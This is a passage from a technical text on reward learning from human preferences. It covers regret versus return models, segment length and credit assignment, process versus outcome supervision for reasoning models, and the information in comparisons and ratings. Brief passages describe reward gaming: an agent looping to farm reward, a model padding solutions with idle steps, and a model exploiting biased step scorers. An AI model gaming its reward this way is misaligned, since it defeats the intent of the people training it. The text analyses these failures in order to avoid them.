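The first is that people may make no mistakes. The earlier example, in which a risky action gives either a prize or −10, shows how judgments of return can then fail to identify the right action when outcomes are random. People who judge return give the same answers whether the prize is 9 or 11, though the risk is worth taking only for 11. People who judge regret rank both risky outcomes above the safe one if the prize is 11, and below it if the prize is 9. Their answers identify the right action, but only because, when the prize is 11, they prefer a run that lost 10 to a safe run that lost nothing.

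Errorless answers can also fail in deterministic tasks. Suppose an agent can end a task in one step with a reward of −10, or in two steps with a reward of −4 each. The two-step route is better, with a total of −8, but it would be worse if each step gave −6, for a total of −12. In both cases, people who compare single steps by reward prefer either step of the longer route to the −10 step, so their answers can't show which route is better. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such an example for any fixed segment length.

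The second failure is that comparing segments of equal length leaves a constant in the reward unknown. This constant can change which policy is best when runs differ in length, even if the answers are noisy.

The third concerns single-step segments when the learner doesn't know the discount factor. The return of a single step is its reward, which doesn't depend on the discount factor. In the robot example, the same one-step comparisons would fit a person with $\gamma = 1$, for whom the path is best, and a person with $\gamma = 0.5$, for whom the robot should stay put. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the path is worth −1 − 0.5 + 1.25 = −0.25 and the flowerbed route −0.5. Regret depends on the discount factor even for a single step, because it includes the value of the next state.

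These failures seem to contradict Skalse and colleagues' theorem that noisy comparisons of segments determine the reward of every possible step. But the theorem makes a different assumption at each point:

| Knox and colleagues' failure of return | What Skalse and colleagues' theorem assumes |
|---|---|
| People make no mistakes | People make mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with a known $\beta$ |
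| The two segments have equal length | Segments can have any length |
| The learner doesn't know the discount factor | The learner knows it |

Another difference is that Skalse and colleagues want to identify the reward itself, while Knox and colleagues want to identify only the best policies. Comparisons based on regret never determine the reward completely, because potential shaping changes the reward but leaves advantages, and therefore regret, unchanged. Stepping into the flowerbed has a regret of 1 and staying put has a regret of 3 under both the flat reward and the true reward. Comparisons based on regret therefore cannot rule out the flat reward, regardless of the segments' lengths or the number of answers people give.

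Comparisons based on regret rule out the reward lowered by 2, which equal-length comparisons based on return can't always do. Under that reward, staying put is best and stepping into the flowerbed has less regret than stepping onto the path, but people with the true reward would prefer the step onto the path.

So even when two people see the same clips, the one who judges return can give information that transfers to a new environment, while the one who judges regret gives more reliable information about how to act in the current one.

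### Which model fits people's answers

Knox and colleagues tested the models on a delivery game. The player drives a van around a 10-by-10 grid, paying 1 for each ordinary square and 2 for brick. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep costs 50, and either event ends the run. Participants learned the rules, with these values given as amounts of money, and practised driving the van. They then compared pairs of short segments, mostly three steps long. After removing people who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 of the 143 participants.

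On answers not used for fitting, the average misfit was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for return and 0.57 for regret. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 56% for the answer a person gave. Regret fits better than return but still leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained.

A more flexible model, which gives separate weights to a segment's return, the value of its last state and the value of its first state, shows where the improvement comes from. The return model corresponds to weights of 1, 0 and 0, and the regret model to 1, 1 and −1. With the weight on return set to 1, the best-fitting weights on the last and first states were 0.94 and −0.53, with a misfit of 0.55. People therefore gave the value of the van's last state almost as much weight as its return, but subtracted only about half the value of its first state.

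The regret model's advantage was greatest when the program had to learn a reward from few answers. Knox and colleagues divided the data into parts and learned a reward from each part. When each part had roughly 180 or more answers, both models always produced near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often than the other model.

The comparison was much more lopsided with only the first round of data, in which both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before the run ended. From these answers alone, the return model always produced worse driving than moving the van at random, whereas the regret model always came close to the best possible result. Knox and colleagues then collected pairs in which one run ended earlier, specifically to help the return model. The return model's failure in the first round therefore reflects the missing constant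 as well as a poor description of people.

Regret takes more work to compute. The program needs the values under the best policy for its current reward estimate, and these change each time it adjusts that estimate. Knox and colleagues approximated them using policies prepared in advance for 70 other rewards. The program stored how often each policy would encounter features such as coins, roadblocks and brick. It could then quickly calculate what each policy would earn under a new reward and rely mainly on the best of them. Finding a suitable set of policies would be harder in a large environment.

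The game also favours regret because participants knew the rules and could see the whole map, so they could judge which moves were wasteful. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot may not know what the best action would have been.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge regret, most reward learners have used the wrong model, yet many have worked well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. A standard learner fits numbers whose sum over each segment predicts people's choices. When people judge regret, these numbers are the advantages under the best policy, which the engineer mistakes for rewards.

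With perfect estimates, this mistake doesn't change the best policies. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so no run can total more than 0, and only runs made up entirely of best actions reach it. In the robot's case, the path totals 0, the flowerbed route −1 and staying put −3. The advantages are the true rewards after potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. This shaping makes learning easier because the agent finds out immediately whether an action was suboptimal. In 100 simulated grid worlds, agents needed less experience to learn from the advantages than from the true reward.

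Equal-length comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every number, so estimates from real data can be off by a constant that changes what the robot does. Suppose the robot can again step back from C to B, which has an advantage of −2. If the program adds 1.5 to every number, moving from B to C gives 1.5 and moving back gives −0.5. Each loop earns 1, so the robot never finishes. If the program instead subtracts 2.5 from every number, the path totals −7.5, the flowerbed route −6 and staying put −5.5, so the robot stays at S.

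Neither error matters if the robot picks the action with the highest number in each square, because adding the same amount to every action leaves their order unchanged. Knox and colleagues recommend using the learned function this way when people judge regret, which also saves the computation needed to run reinforcement learning on it.

They suggest that engineers who don't want to commit to either model include steps after the end of a run in the comparisons, with a reward fixed at 0. In 30 simulated grid worlds, this brought the highest number in each state closer to 0 and greatly improved agents that treated the numbers as rewards. It didn't remove the problem completely. Across 1,080 runs, the two ways of using the learned function sometimes gave different results, and the best predictor of this was whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. The agent avoids finishing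 when the total is positive and tries to finish when it is negative. All the answers in these experiments came from programs that followed the regret model, so the results show the effects of the mistake but not how often real people cause it.

The argument also changes how to interpret RLHF for chatbots. In the methods that Knox and colleagues discuss, people compare single responses, and training then maximizes each response's score without considering later turns. If the score is a reward, this amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, which is hard to justify in a conversation with several turns. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for later turns, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. The training procedure is the same under both readings, but it would differ if the engineer wanted to learn a reward that counts later turns.

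### Influencing which quantity people judge

An engineer can try to get people to compare segments the way the preference model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits how they already compare them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with the delivery game. They left the rewards unchanged and tried to alter only how participants used them to compare segments.

In one experiment, the screen displayed each segment's return or regret. This experiment is a proof of concept, because calculating these numbers requires the reward that the program is supposed to learn. In another, participants learned to calculate one of the quantities, practised with feedback and were told to use it. A variation trained people on the delivery game and then tested them on a space game with different rewards.

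The simplest experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The group meant to judge return saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the group meant to judge regret saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A final version added tunnels that took the van to a random exit, so that regret and the change in expected return could differ.

The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with an errorless version of the intended model.

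| Intervention | Intended quantity | People with / without it | Agreement without it | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training on another game | Return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
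| Training on another game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Changing the question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Changing the question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In all four experiments without tunnels, people's answers agreed more with regret than with return when there was no intervention. This supports the earlier finding, but in three of the four, both segments in a pair started in the same place, so the value of the starting state cancels out. Those three experiments show that people care where a segment ends, but they don't test whether people adjust for where it began. With tunnels, the control group's answers fitted regret and the change in expected return about equally well, which leaves open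 whether people discount luck.

People were easier to move towards return, partly because they started further from it. Training in regret had no effect on answers in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained in return. But they also agreed more with the rule they had learned, at 6.6 against 4.8, so people can apparently find regret the more sensible standard and still have trouble calculating it.

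The evidence that changing the question works is weaker. The wording for return had a statistically significant effect. The wording for regret slightly improved the fit of the noisy model, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and agreement with the errorless model fell. With tunnels, neither wording significantly moved people towards its intended model. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", meant to elicit the change in expected return, significantly moved answers towards regret instead.

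The groups were small, and the significance tests treat each answer as a separate observation, although each person gave up to 50 answers. In the training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from each of the return and control groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so some of the difference between groups could come from who remained.

Closer agreement between people's answers and a model didn't always produce a better reward. In the delivery game, people trained to judge return did it much more consistently, but the return model learned poorly from their answers. The dataset had too few pairs in which one run reached the destination early, so the constant was again hard to determine. Adding 50 such pairs, with answers generated by a program, improved the results.

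Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a program could collect both kinds of judgment, since judgments of return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and judgments of regret show whether buying the ticket was wise. In the robot example, noisy comparisons of single steps by return determine the reward for each square up to a constant $c$. The regret of stepping into the flowerbed is then $1 + c$, as long as the path remains the best route. If noisy comparisons by regret show that this regret is 1, $c$ must be 0, and the program knows all four rewards. It can combine the answers this way only if it knows whether each person was judging return or regret.

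## How much behaviour one query should cover

A designer who knows which quantity people judge must still decide how much behaviour to show them. A longer span lets one answer cover more steps but makes credit assignment harder.

### Credit assignment

Feedback on complete routes gave only two equations for the robot's four unknown rewards, while exact state ratings gave all four values. This difference grows with longer runs. If a run passes through 100 different states, reporting its return gives one equation with 100 unknowns, but rating every state would take 100 answers.

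Overlapping runs help the program divide up the totals. Suppose a robot has to cross a bridge, which it can approach from the north or the south, and can then turn left or right. People report returns of 4 for north-left, 6 for north-right and 5 for south-left. Turning right adds 2 and coming from the south adds 1, so south-right must have a return of 7, although nobody has rated it. The returns still don't show how much of each total came before the bridge. Moving 10 points from one side of the bridge to the other wouldn't change any total, but this is potential shaping, so it doesn't affect which route is best.

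Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this. They compare *outcome supervision*, which gives one label per run, with *process supervision*, which gives a label at every step. In their basic setting, the program has a fixed set of recorded runs, each with its total $Y$, and chooses the rewards that fit the totals best:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau, Y)} \Big(Y - \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2$$

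The fitted rewards could be too high early in a run and too low later, so that the errors cancel in the recorded runs but not in the runs of a new policy. The proof rules this out for states that the recorded runs visit often. The recorded runs reach such a state through many different openings and leave it through many different continuations. If the error varied between openings, the continuations couldn't cancel it every time. The error before the state must therefore be nearly constant across openings, so it still cancels when a new policy combines an old opening with a different continuation.

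The recorded runs therefore have to cover the individual steps a good policy would take, but not its complete runs. If a robot chooses a branch by coin toss at each of 20 forks in a row, and both branches of each fork lead to the next one, any particular route appears in about one run in a million, but each branch appears in half of the runs. The number of runs in Jia and colleagues' guarantee grows with the second ratio, which is 2, instead of the first, which is $2^{20}$.

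Learning from one label per run can still take more runs than learning from a label at every step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, a program given only each run's total reward needs a number of runs proportional to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. With a reward at every step, the known minimum is proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The two differ by a factor of $H$, which is 100 for 100-step runs.

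Step labels reduce the number of runs needed but, on a rough count, not the number of labels. Each run needs $H$ step labels, so $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ runs need $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Step labels are most useful when runs are hard to collect, or when judging a step takes much less time than judging a run.

Ren and Xie show that replacing the totals with Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole runs keeps the main dependence on $H$, although the constants depend on how much returns can differ. Jia and colleagues' guarantee for comparisons includes the factor $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible return. It is large because people almost always choose the better of two runs with very different returns, so their answers barely show how big the difference is.

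An agent that collects its own data can face a much harder problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a two-step task where the agent knows how the environment works but has to learn a reward with $d$ parameters. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough if the agent sees the reward for each step, but the number needed grows exponentially in $d$ if it sees only the total for each run. They also show that fitting a reward model and then using it to guide exploration can fail however many runs the agent collects, because an error in the model can keep the agent away from the runs that would correct it. Their algorithm estimates the rewards and the values together.

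### Totals and verdicts on segments

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced the analysis of spans between one step and a whole run, which Liu and colleagues later extended to large state spaces. Du and colleagues found the same contrast: finer segments help a lot with verdicts but hardly at all with totals.

The result for totals follows from how the noise adds up. In Du and colleagues' model, every step adds its own random error. If the error of one step has variance 1, the total for a 100-step run has variance 100. Cutting the run into 20 segments gives 20 reports with variance 5 each, and their sum again has variance 100. The agent has to find the best runs, so it needs accurate totals for whole runs, and the shorter reports don't make those more accurate.

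A person's errors may not grow this way. If the error in each report has a variance of 1, however long the segment, the error in the sum of 20 reports has a variance of 20, while the error in a single report on the whole run has a variance of 1. Longer segments would then give better estimates of the total.

Verdicts on long segments have a different weakness, which is that they can hide a single bad step. Suppose every step of a 100-step run gives a reward of 0.5, for a total of 50. If one step is a mistake and gives −0.5 instead, the total is 49. Under the logistic formula, people would call both runs good practically every time. A five-step segment without the mistake has a total of 2.5 and gets a "good" verdict 92% of the time. With the mistake, its total is 1.5 and it gets a "good" verdict 82% of the time, a drop the program can detect after a modest number of answers.

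This produces the factor $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$ in the reward that the agent forgoes while learning from $m$ segments per run. Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a nearly identical exponential factor in the worst case. In their experiment with verdicts, each run had 100 steps, with rewards of up to 0.5 in size, and was split into 1 to 100 segments. The factor is about 72 billion for one segment and 3.5 for 20. The measured loss didn't have to match these numbers, but it rose steeply as the segments got longer. With totals, in a smaller environment, it stayed almost flat. Programs generated all the answers from the assumed formulas.

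Long runs are less of a problem for comparisons than for verdicts if the designer pairs runs of similar quality, because a comparison depends only on the difference between the two returns. People who compare the run worth 50 with the run worth 49 would choose the better one 73% of the time.

The segments don't have to be equally long. Liu and colleagues let the program cut each run wherever it likes, even in response to the states the agent has visited. Equal segments gave the best guarantee, because one long segment can spoil it. The guarantee contains the square root of a sum with one term per segment,

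$$\sum_{i} \frac{1}{F'(\ell_i\, r_{\max})}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the segment's length and $F'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. For a 100-step run with $r_{\max} = 0.1$, the sum is about 301 for two segments of 50 steps and about 8,110 for segments of 90 and 10.

Du and colleagues still give a reason to cut unevenly. They point out that someone judging a drive can concentrate on one manoeuvre at a time, such as crossing an intersection, reversing or parking. These manoeuvres take different amounts of time, and a cut halfway through one could make both parts harder to judge. The formulas assume people are equally reliable wherever the cuts fall, so they can't show whether equal lengths or complete manoeuvres work better in practice.

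### Clips and single frames in 2017

Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to compare clips of 1 to 2 seconds, and each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds. Earlier work by Akrour and colleagues had asked about whole trajectories. Compared with that work, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many answers with less than 10 times as much human time.

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Very short clips saved little time because people needed a while to understand what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time people took grew roughly in proportion to clip length, so the team aimed for the shortest clips in that range.

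Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons of single frames on the simulated robots, using 700 answers from a program with access to the true reward. The agents did much worse than with clips, and the researchers concluded that getting the same result from single frames would take significantly more comparisons. They didn't run this test on Atari games, where their reward model needed several consecutive frames as input.

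Ties are another reason to prefer clips to single frames when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of scoring a point in each frame. Two single frames both contain no points 98% of the time, so a perfectly accurate judge would nearly always declare a tie. Two clips of 25 frames both contain no points only about 60% of the time. Christiano and colleagues report that many pairs of Atari clips tied at zero, but that using clips instead of single states kept ties from becoming a large majority.

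Their clips could still be too short. The agent trained with human feedback failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. In Atari games generally, people often found longer clips easier to compare because they provided more context.

In another test, Christiano and colleagues still used clips but trained the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward instead of fitting it to comparisons. Exact totals contain all the information in the comparisons and more, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. They attribute this to the wide variation in the size of the rewards, which made the totals hard to fit. In the Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

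No person gave a score, so this result concerns how well a neural network learns from each form of feedback, not how well people give it. Separately, Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than scores.

### When a single state can't show what matters

Short queries can also leave out what people care about. Suppose a garden robot passes an east tap and a west tap that water the same plant. To use a tap, it leaves the main path and returns to the same square. One watering helps the plant, but a second kills it. People therefore prefer a run that uses just one tap to a run that uses neither, and a run that uses neither to a run that uses both.

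No reward for individual steps fits this ranking if the state records only the robot's position. Let $e$ and $w$ be the total rewards for the detours to the east and west taps, and $c$ the return of the rest of the run. The ranking requires

$$c + e > c, \qquad c + w > c, \qquad c + e + w < c$$

The first two conditions make $e$ and $w$ positive, so their sum is positive, but the third condition makes the sum negative.

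More data doesn't help, and what the robot does depends on which runs people compare. Suppose people judge the four runs as if their returns were 0 for no tap, 1 for either tap and −1 for both, and make Bradley–Terry errors with $\beta = 1$. If they compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting reward for each tap is about −0.39, and the robot leaves the plant dry. If the data contain no run that uses both taps, the best fit is +1 for each, and the robot uses both and kills the plant.

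Adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state records whether the robot has already watered the plant, the program can assign +1 to the first watering and −2 to the second.

| Run | Return people have in mind | Best fit without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| East tap only | 1 | −0.39 | 1 |
| West tap only | 1 | −0.39 | 1 |
| Both taps | −1 | −0.78 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

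This helps only if the person can see what the memory records, as with the robot that could enter C through a gate or over a hedge. The designer can either show a stretch of behaviour long enough to include both taps or display the record next to the picture. With the record displayed, a rating of a single state is enough again.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this difficulty is general. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current step. A task can be defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and they prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

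In one of their examples, an agent moves between two states, has two actions in each, and should choose a different action in each state. The acceptable policies are action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so choosing the same action in both states is also optimal, although it violates the task. In another example, a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always keeps to the same one.

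Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It turns the task into a list of inequalities like the three for the taps and checks whether any numbers satisfy them all. They applied it to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. This was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

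As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out, these limits apply to rewards that depend on the environment's own states, which is why extra memory can remove them. Another solution is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some collection of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the garden robot, a designer could count visits to the taps and require the count to be at least 1 and at most 1.

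A reward learner needs little extra memory if the designer knows what to record. Recording whether the robot has watered the plant, for example, at most doubles the number of states. A designer who doesn't know what matters might have to record everything, and Abel and colleagues note that rewards based on the full history are hard to learn because there are so many possible histories. There are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten visits among 20 squares. Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari reward model four consecutive frames, which is enough to show which way a ball is moving but not whether the agent visited a tap a minute ago. For longer dependencies, they suggest a recurrent network, which carries a learned summary forward from step to step.

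### When every step has to succeed

History also matters in tasks where one mistake ruins the run. Suppose a robot has to choose between two switches 20 times and succeeds only if every choice is right. A run with 19 correct choices gets the same label as a run with none, so the program can't combine parts of different runs as it did at the bridge.

Ren and Xie prove that for tasks of this kind, the number of runs a program needs when it learns from a fixed set of labelled runs can grow like $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of choices in a run. With 20 choices, their bound implies that getting within 1/8 of the best success rate can take more than 260,000 runs. If someone instead marked every choice in a single run as right or wrong, the program would know the whole correct sequence, because a wrong choice means the other switch was right.

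Adding memory makes the return a sum of step rewards again, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. If the program tracks whether the robot has made a mistake so far, it can give a reward of 1 for completing the last choice without any mistakes and 0 for everything else. But a robot that chooses at random finishes without a mistake only about once in a million runs. The recorded runs therefore no longer cover the steps that a good policy would take, and Jia and colleagues' guarantee requires that coverage.

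### Reasoning steps and final answers

The same choice of span arises for language models that solve mathematics problems. The trajectory is a written solution, each step is a piece of reasoning, and the outcome is whether the final answer is correct. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that the text is fully readable, but that deciding whether a step is valid may take an expert or a formal proof. It also defines an intermediate option, with a label at every $k$-th step.

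Lightman and colleagues tested both extremes in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). One model wrote solutions, and a second model, the verifier, learned to judge whether they were correct, either from automatic checks of the final answers or from people's judgments of each step. Lightman and colleagues released the step labels as a dataset called PRM800K. A review of such techniques, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), puts the improvement from step labels at about 8%. But step labels take more work, because a ten-step solution needs up to ten human judgments, whereas a program can check the final answer with almost no effort.

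Jia and colleagues argue that any such gap probably comes from the training algorithms, not from outcomes containing too little information. Their theorem supports this best when different runs pass through the same states. For a language model, the state is usually the entire text so far, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that covering every step then essentially means covering every complete text. In the example with 20 forks, the ratio rises from 2 back to $2^{20}$. Step labels have the same problem in the worst case, so the theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that a manageable amount of data is enough for either kind of label.

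Many developers now estimate step labels without asking people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common method in which a model completes a partial solution many times, and the latest step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. This score measures the value of the partial solution rather than the correctness of the step, so a wrong step can score well if the model usually notices the mistake later, and a correct step can score badly if the remaining steps are difficult.

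*AutoPSV* (2024) avoids the repeated completions. It trains a verifier on final outcomes. The verifier's score for a partial solution estimates the chance of ending with a correct answer, and a large enough fall in this score from one step to the next marks an error.

These chances are values, so a program that uses them directly as rewards repeats the mistake that sent the robot back and forth between B and C. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of solving a problem, and the chance after each of its three steps is 80%, 80% and 100%. If the reward for each step is the chance itself, the solution earns 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6. The model could earn 8 more by inserting ten idle steps that leave the chance at 80%. If the reward is the change in the chance, the solution earns 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5, and idle steps add nothing.

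In this setting, the changes are advantages. Jia and colleagues prove that using advantages under any policy as rewards preserves the best policy, while using $Q$ can lead to a worse one. Idle steps are also a practical concern. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) lists overly long or unnecessary reasoning among the risks of step rewards that have no overall constraint.

A model may even learn to check a solution's steps when it is rewarded only for judging the outcome correctly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes out its thoughts before it judges whether a solution succeeds. If success depends closely on whether the steps are right, accurate judgments require thoughts that contain information about the steps. The argument weakens when solutions can succeed despite wrong steps. In a four-option multiple-choice test,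 for example, a solution with worthless reasoning can still be right a quarter of the time. The argument also weakens when the underlying model isn't capable enough to express the information it needs as faithful step-by-step reasoning.

Step labels are useful only if they are accurate, and their source can matter as much as how much behaviour each one covers. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compared a model trained with step rewards from a deterministic checker to one trained with rewards from GPT-4o-mini, which judged the reasoning. The model trained with the checker reasoned better on every measure. The other model often wrote in an informal, self-questioning style, possibly because GPT-4o-mini wrongly scored that style as careful reasoning. Two other language models scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would agree with those scores.

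Final answers are harder to fake when a reliable program checks them, but they don't show where a solution went wrong. Learned step scorers can help locate the error, but they can be biased, and a model can learn to exploit them. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this as the central trade-off. For programming tasks, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports a compromise that rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct. A polished but wrong solution then gets no reward, but the model also gets no credit for sound steps in a failed attempt, even if only the last of ten steps was wrong.

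## How much information one answer carries

A kind of question that would fully determine the reward given unlimited answers can still reveal too little to be useful when the number of answers is limited. A program might need ten answers to learn the reward or ten million, and that difference matters only when data is limited.

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one *bit*, the amount of information in a fair coin toss. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. People rarely reach these limits. A rater who gives everything a 7 conveys no information, and random errors reduce the information in everyone else's answers.

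Suppose a program knows that the returns of the path and the flowerbed differ by 1, but considers either route equally likely to be the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, a person picks the better route with probability $p = 0.731$. One answer then carries

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) = 0.16 \text{ bits}$$

One answer would carry 0.72 bits if the difference were 3, but only 0.002 bits if it were 0.1. Rating errors also reduce the information in a score. A rater who is equally likely to give the right score, the one above it or the one below it conveys about 1.7 of the 3.3 bits, ignoring the ends of the scale.

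These figures aren't directly comparable, because a score describes one item and a comparison concerns two. A fair test has to use both formats to learn the same thing.

### Why scores don't have to win

In principle, scores should be at least as informative as comparisons, because a program can calculate comparisons from scores. Under the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about the quantity being estimated.

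The theorem covers comparisons that a program calculates from scores, but not those that people make directly, because people don't seem to score each item separately and then subtract. Suppose a rater's scores for the path and the flowerbed each contain a random error with standard deviation 2. The path then gets the higher score only 64% of the time, whereas someone who compares the routes directly with $\beta = 1$ picks it 73% of the time.

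Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 participants, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers, such as the distance between two cities, or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups. Two tasks, rating product taglines and rating search results, had no correct answers, so their "error" is how often people disagreed with one another.

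A year later, the same group republished the results with several changes in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). Each cell of the table lists the figure for comparing first, then the figure for scoring.

| Task | Errors, 2014 paper | Errors, 2015 paper | Median time, 2015 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
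| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Product taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

The gap for distances, the most striking of the 2014 results, shrank from 29 percentage points to 3, and scores did slightly better than comparisons for taglines. Comparisons still produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and took less time in all of them. The times are for a whole task, and one comparison covers two items, so they don't show how long a single answer took.

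Fewer errors about the order aren't enough to make comparisons the better choice, because scores also contain information about the size of the difference.

### One comparison against two ratings

*Fisher information* measures how precisely an answer determines an unknown number. If each answer has Fisher information $I$, the best estimate from many answers has a variance of about $1/(nI)$, where $n$ is the number of answers. For a Bradley–Terry comparison, the information about the difference in return is

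$$I = \beta^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

Shah and colleagues write the model with a noise parameter, which is $1/\beta$. If the difference is 1 and the noise parameter is 1, then $I = 0.731 \times 0.269$, or about 0.197. A hundred comparisons of the path and the flowerbed therefore give an estimate of the difference with a standard error of about 0.23. This is strong evidence that the path is better, but the difference could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 1.4.

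Suppose a person rates each route once, with independent errors of standard deviation $s$. Subtracting one rating from the other gives an estimate of the difference with variance $2s^2$, so the information is $1/(2s^2)$. This equals the 0.197 from one comparison when $s$ is about 1.6. When $s$ is smaller, the two ratings give more information about the difference than one comparison does.

That calculation allows two ratings for every comparison. If every answer costs the same, the designer could buy two comparisons instead, and the break-even point falls to about 1.1. So a rater whose typical error is larger than the difference between the routes can still be as useful as someone who compares them directly.

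### Lopsided pairs

The information in a comparison depends heavily on how far apart the options are. The last column shows how many comparisons it takes to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5.

| Difference in return | Better option chosen | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 |
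| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 600 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.00034 | about 11,900 |

When the difference in reward between two options rises from 1 to 2, the share of people choosing the better one rises from 73% to 88%, which a program can detect from fairly few comparisons. When the difference rises from 8 to 9, the share rises from 99.97% to 99.99%, which takes far more comparisons to detect. Ratings don't have this weakness unless the options are at the ends of the scale. If each rating has an error with standard deviation 1, eight ratings of each option estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5, however large the difference is.

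Answers carry the most information about the difference in reward between two options when the options are equal, even though a person is then equally likely to choose either one. When the options are close, a small change in the difference has the largest effect on how often each is chosen. A learner can infer almost nothing from one answer about such a pair, but it can estimate the difference precisely from many.

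A designer can therefore save effort by avoiding very unequal pairs. The steps into the goal and into the flowerbed differ in reward by 8. If three other steps have rewards between these two, spaced 2 apart, people can compare each step with the next, and the program can add up the four estimated differences. Each pair gets only a quarter of the comparisons, and the errors of the four estimates accumulate, but the total is still about 20 times more precise than an estimate from comparing the two extremes directly.

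### Linking the items

The program can add up differences between items only if a chain of comparisons connects them, and no chain connected the poems to the code. Even when all the items are connected, which pairs are compared affects how quickly the program learns.

Suppose people make $n$ comparisons among ten items and, for simplicity, every comparison has the same information $I$. If they compare all 45 pairs equally often, the estimated difference between any two items has a variance of $9/(nI)$. If they compare each item only with one reference item, the variance of the difference between two of the other items is $18/(nI)$. If they compare the items in a single chain, the variance of the difference between its two ends is $81/(nI)$, because the variances of nine links add up and each link gets only a ninth of the comparisons.

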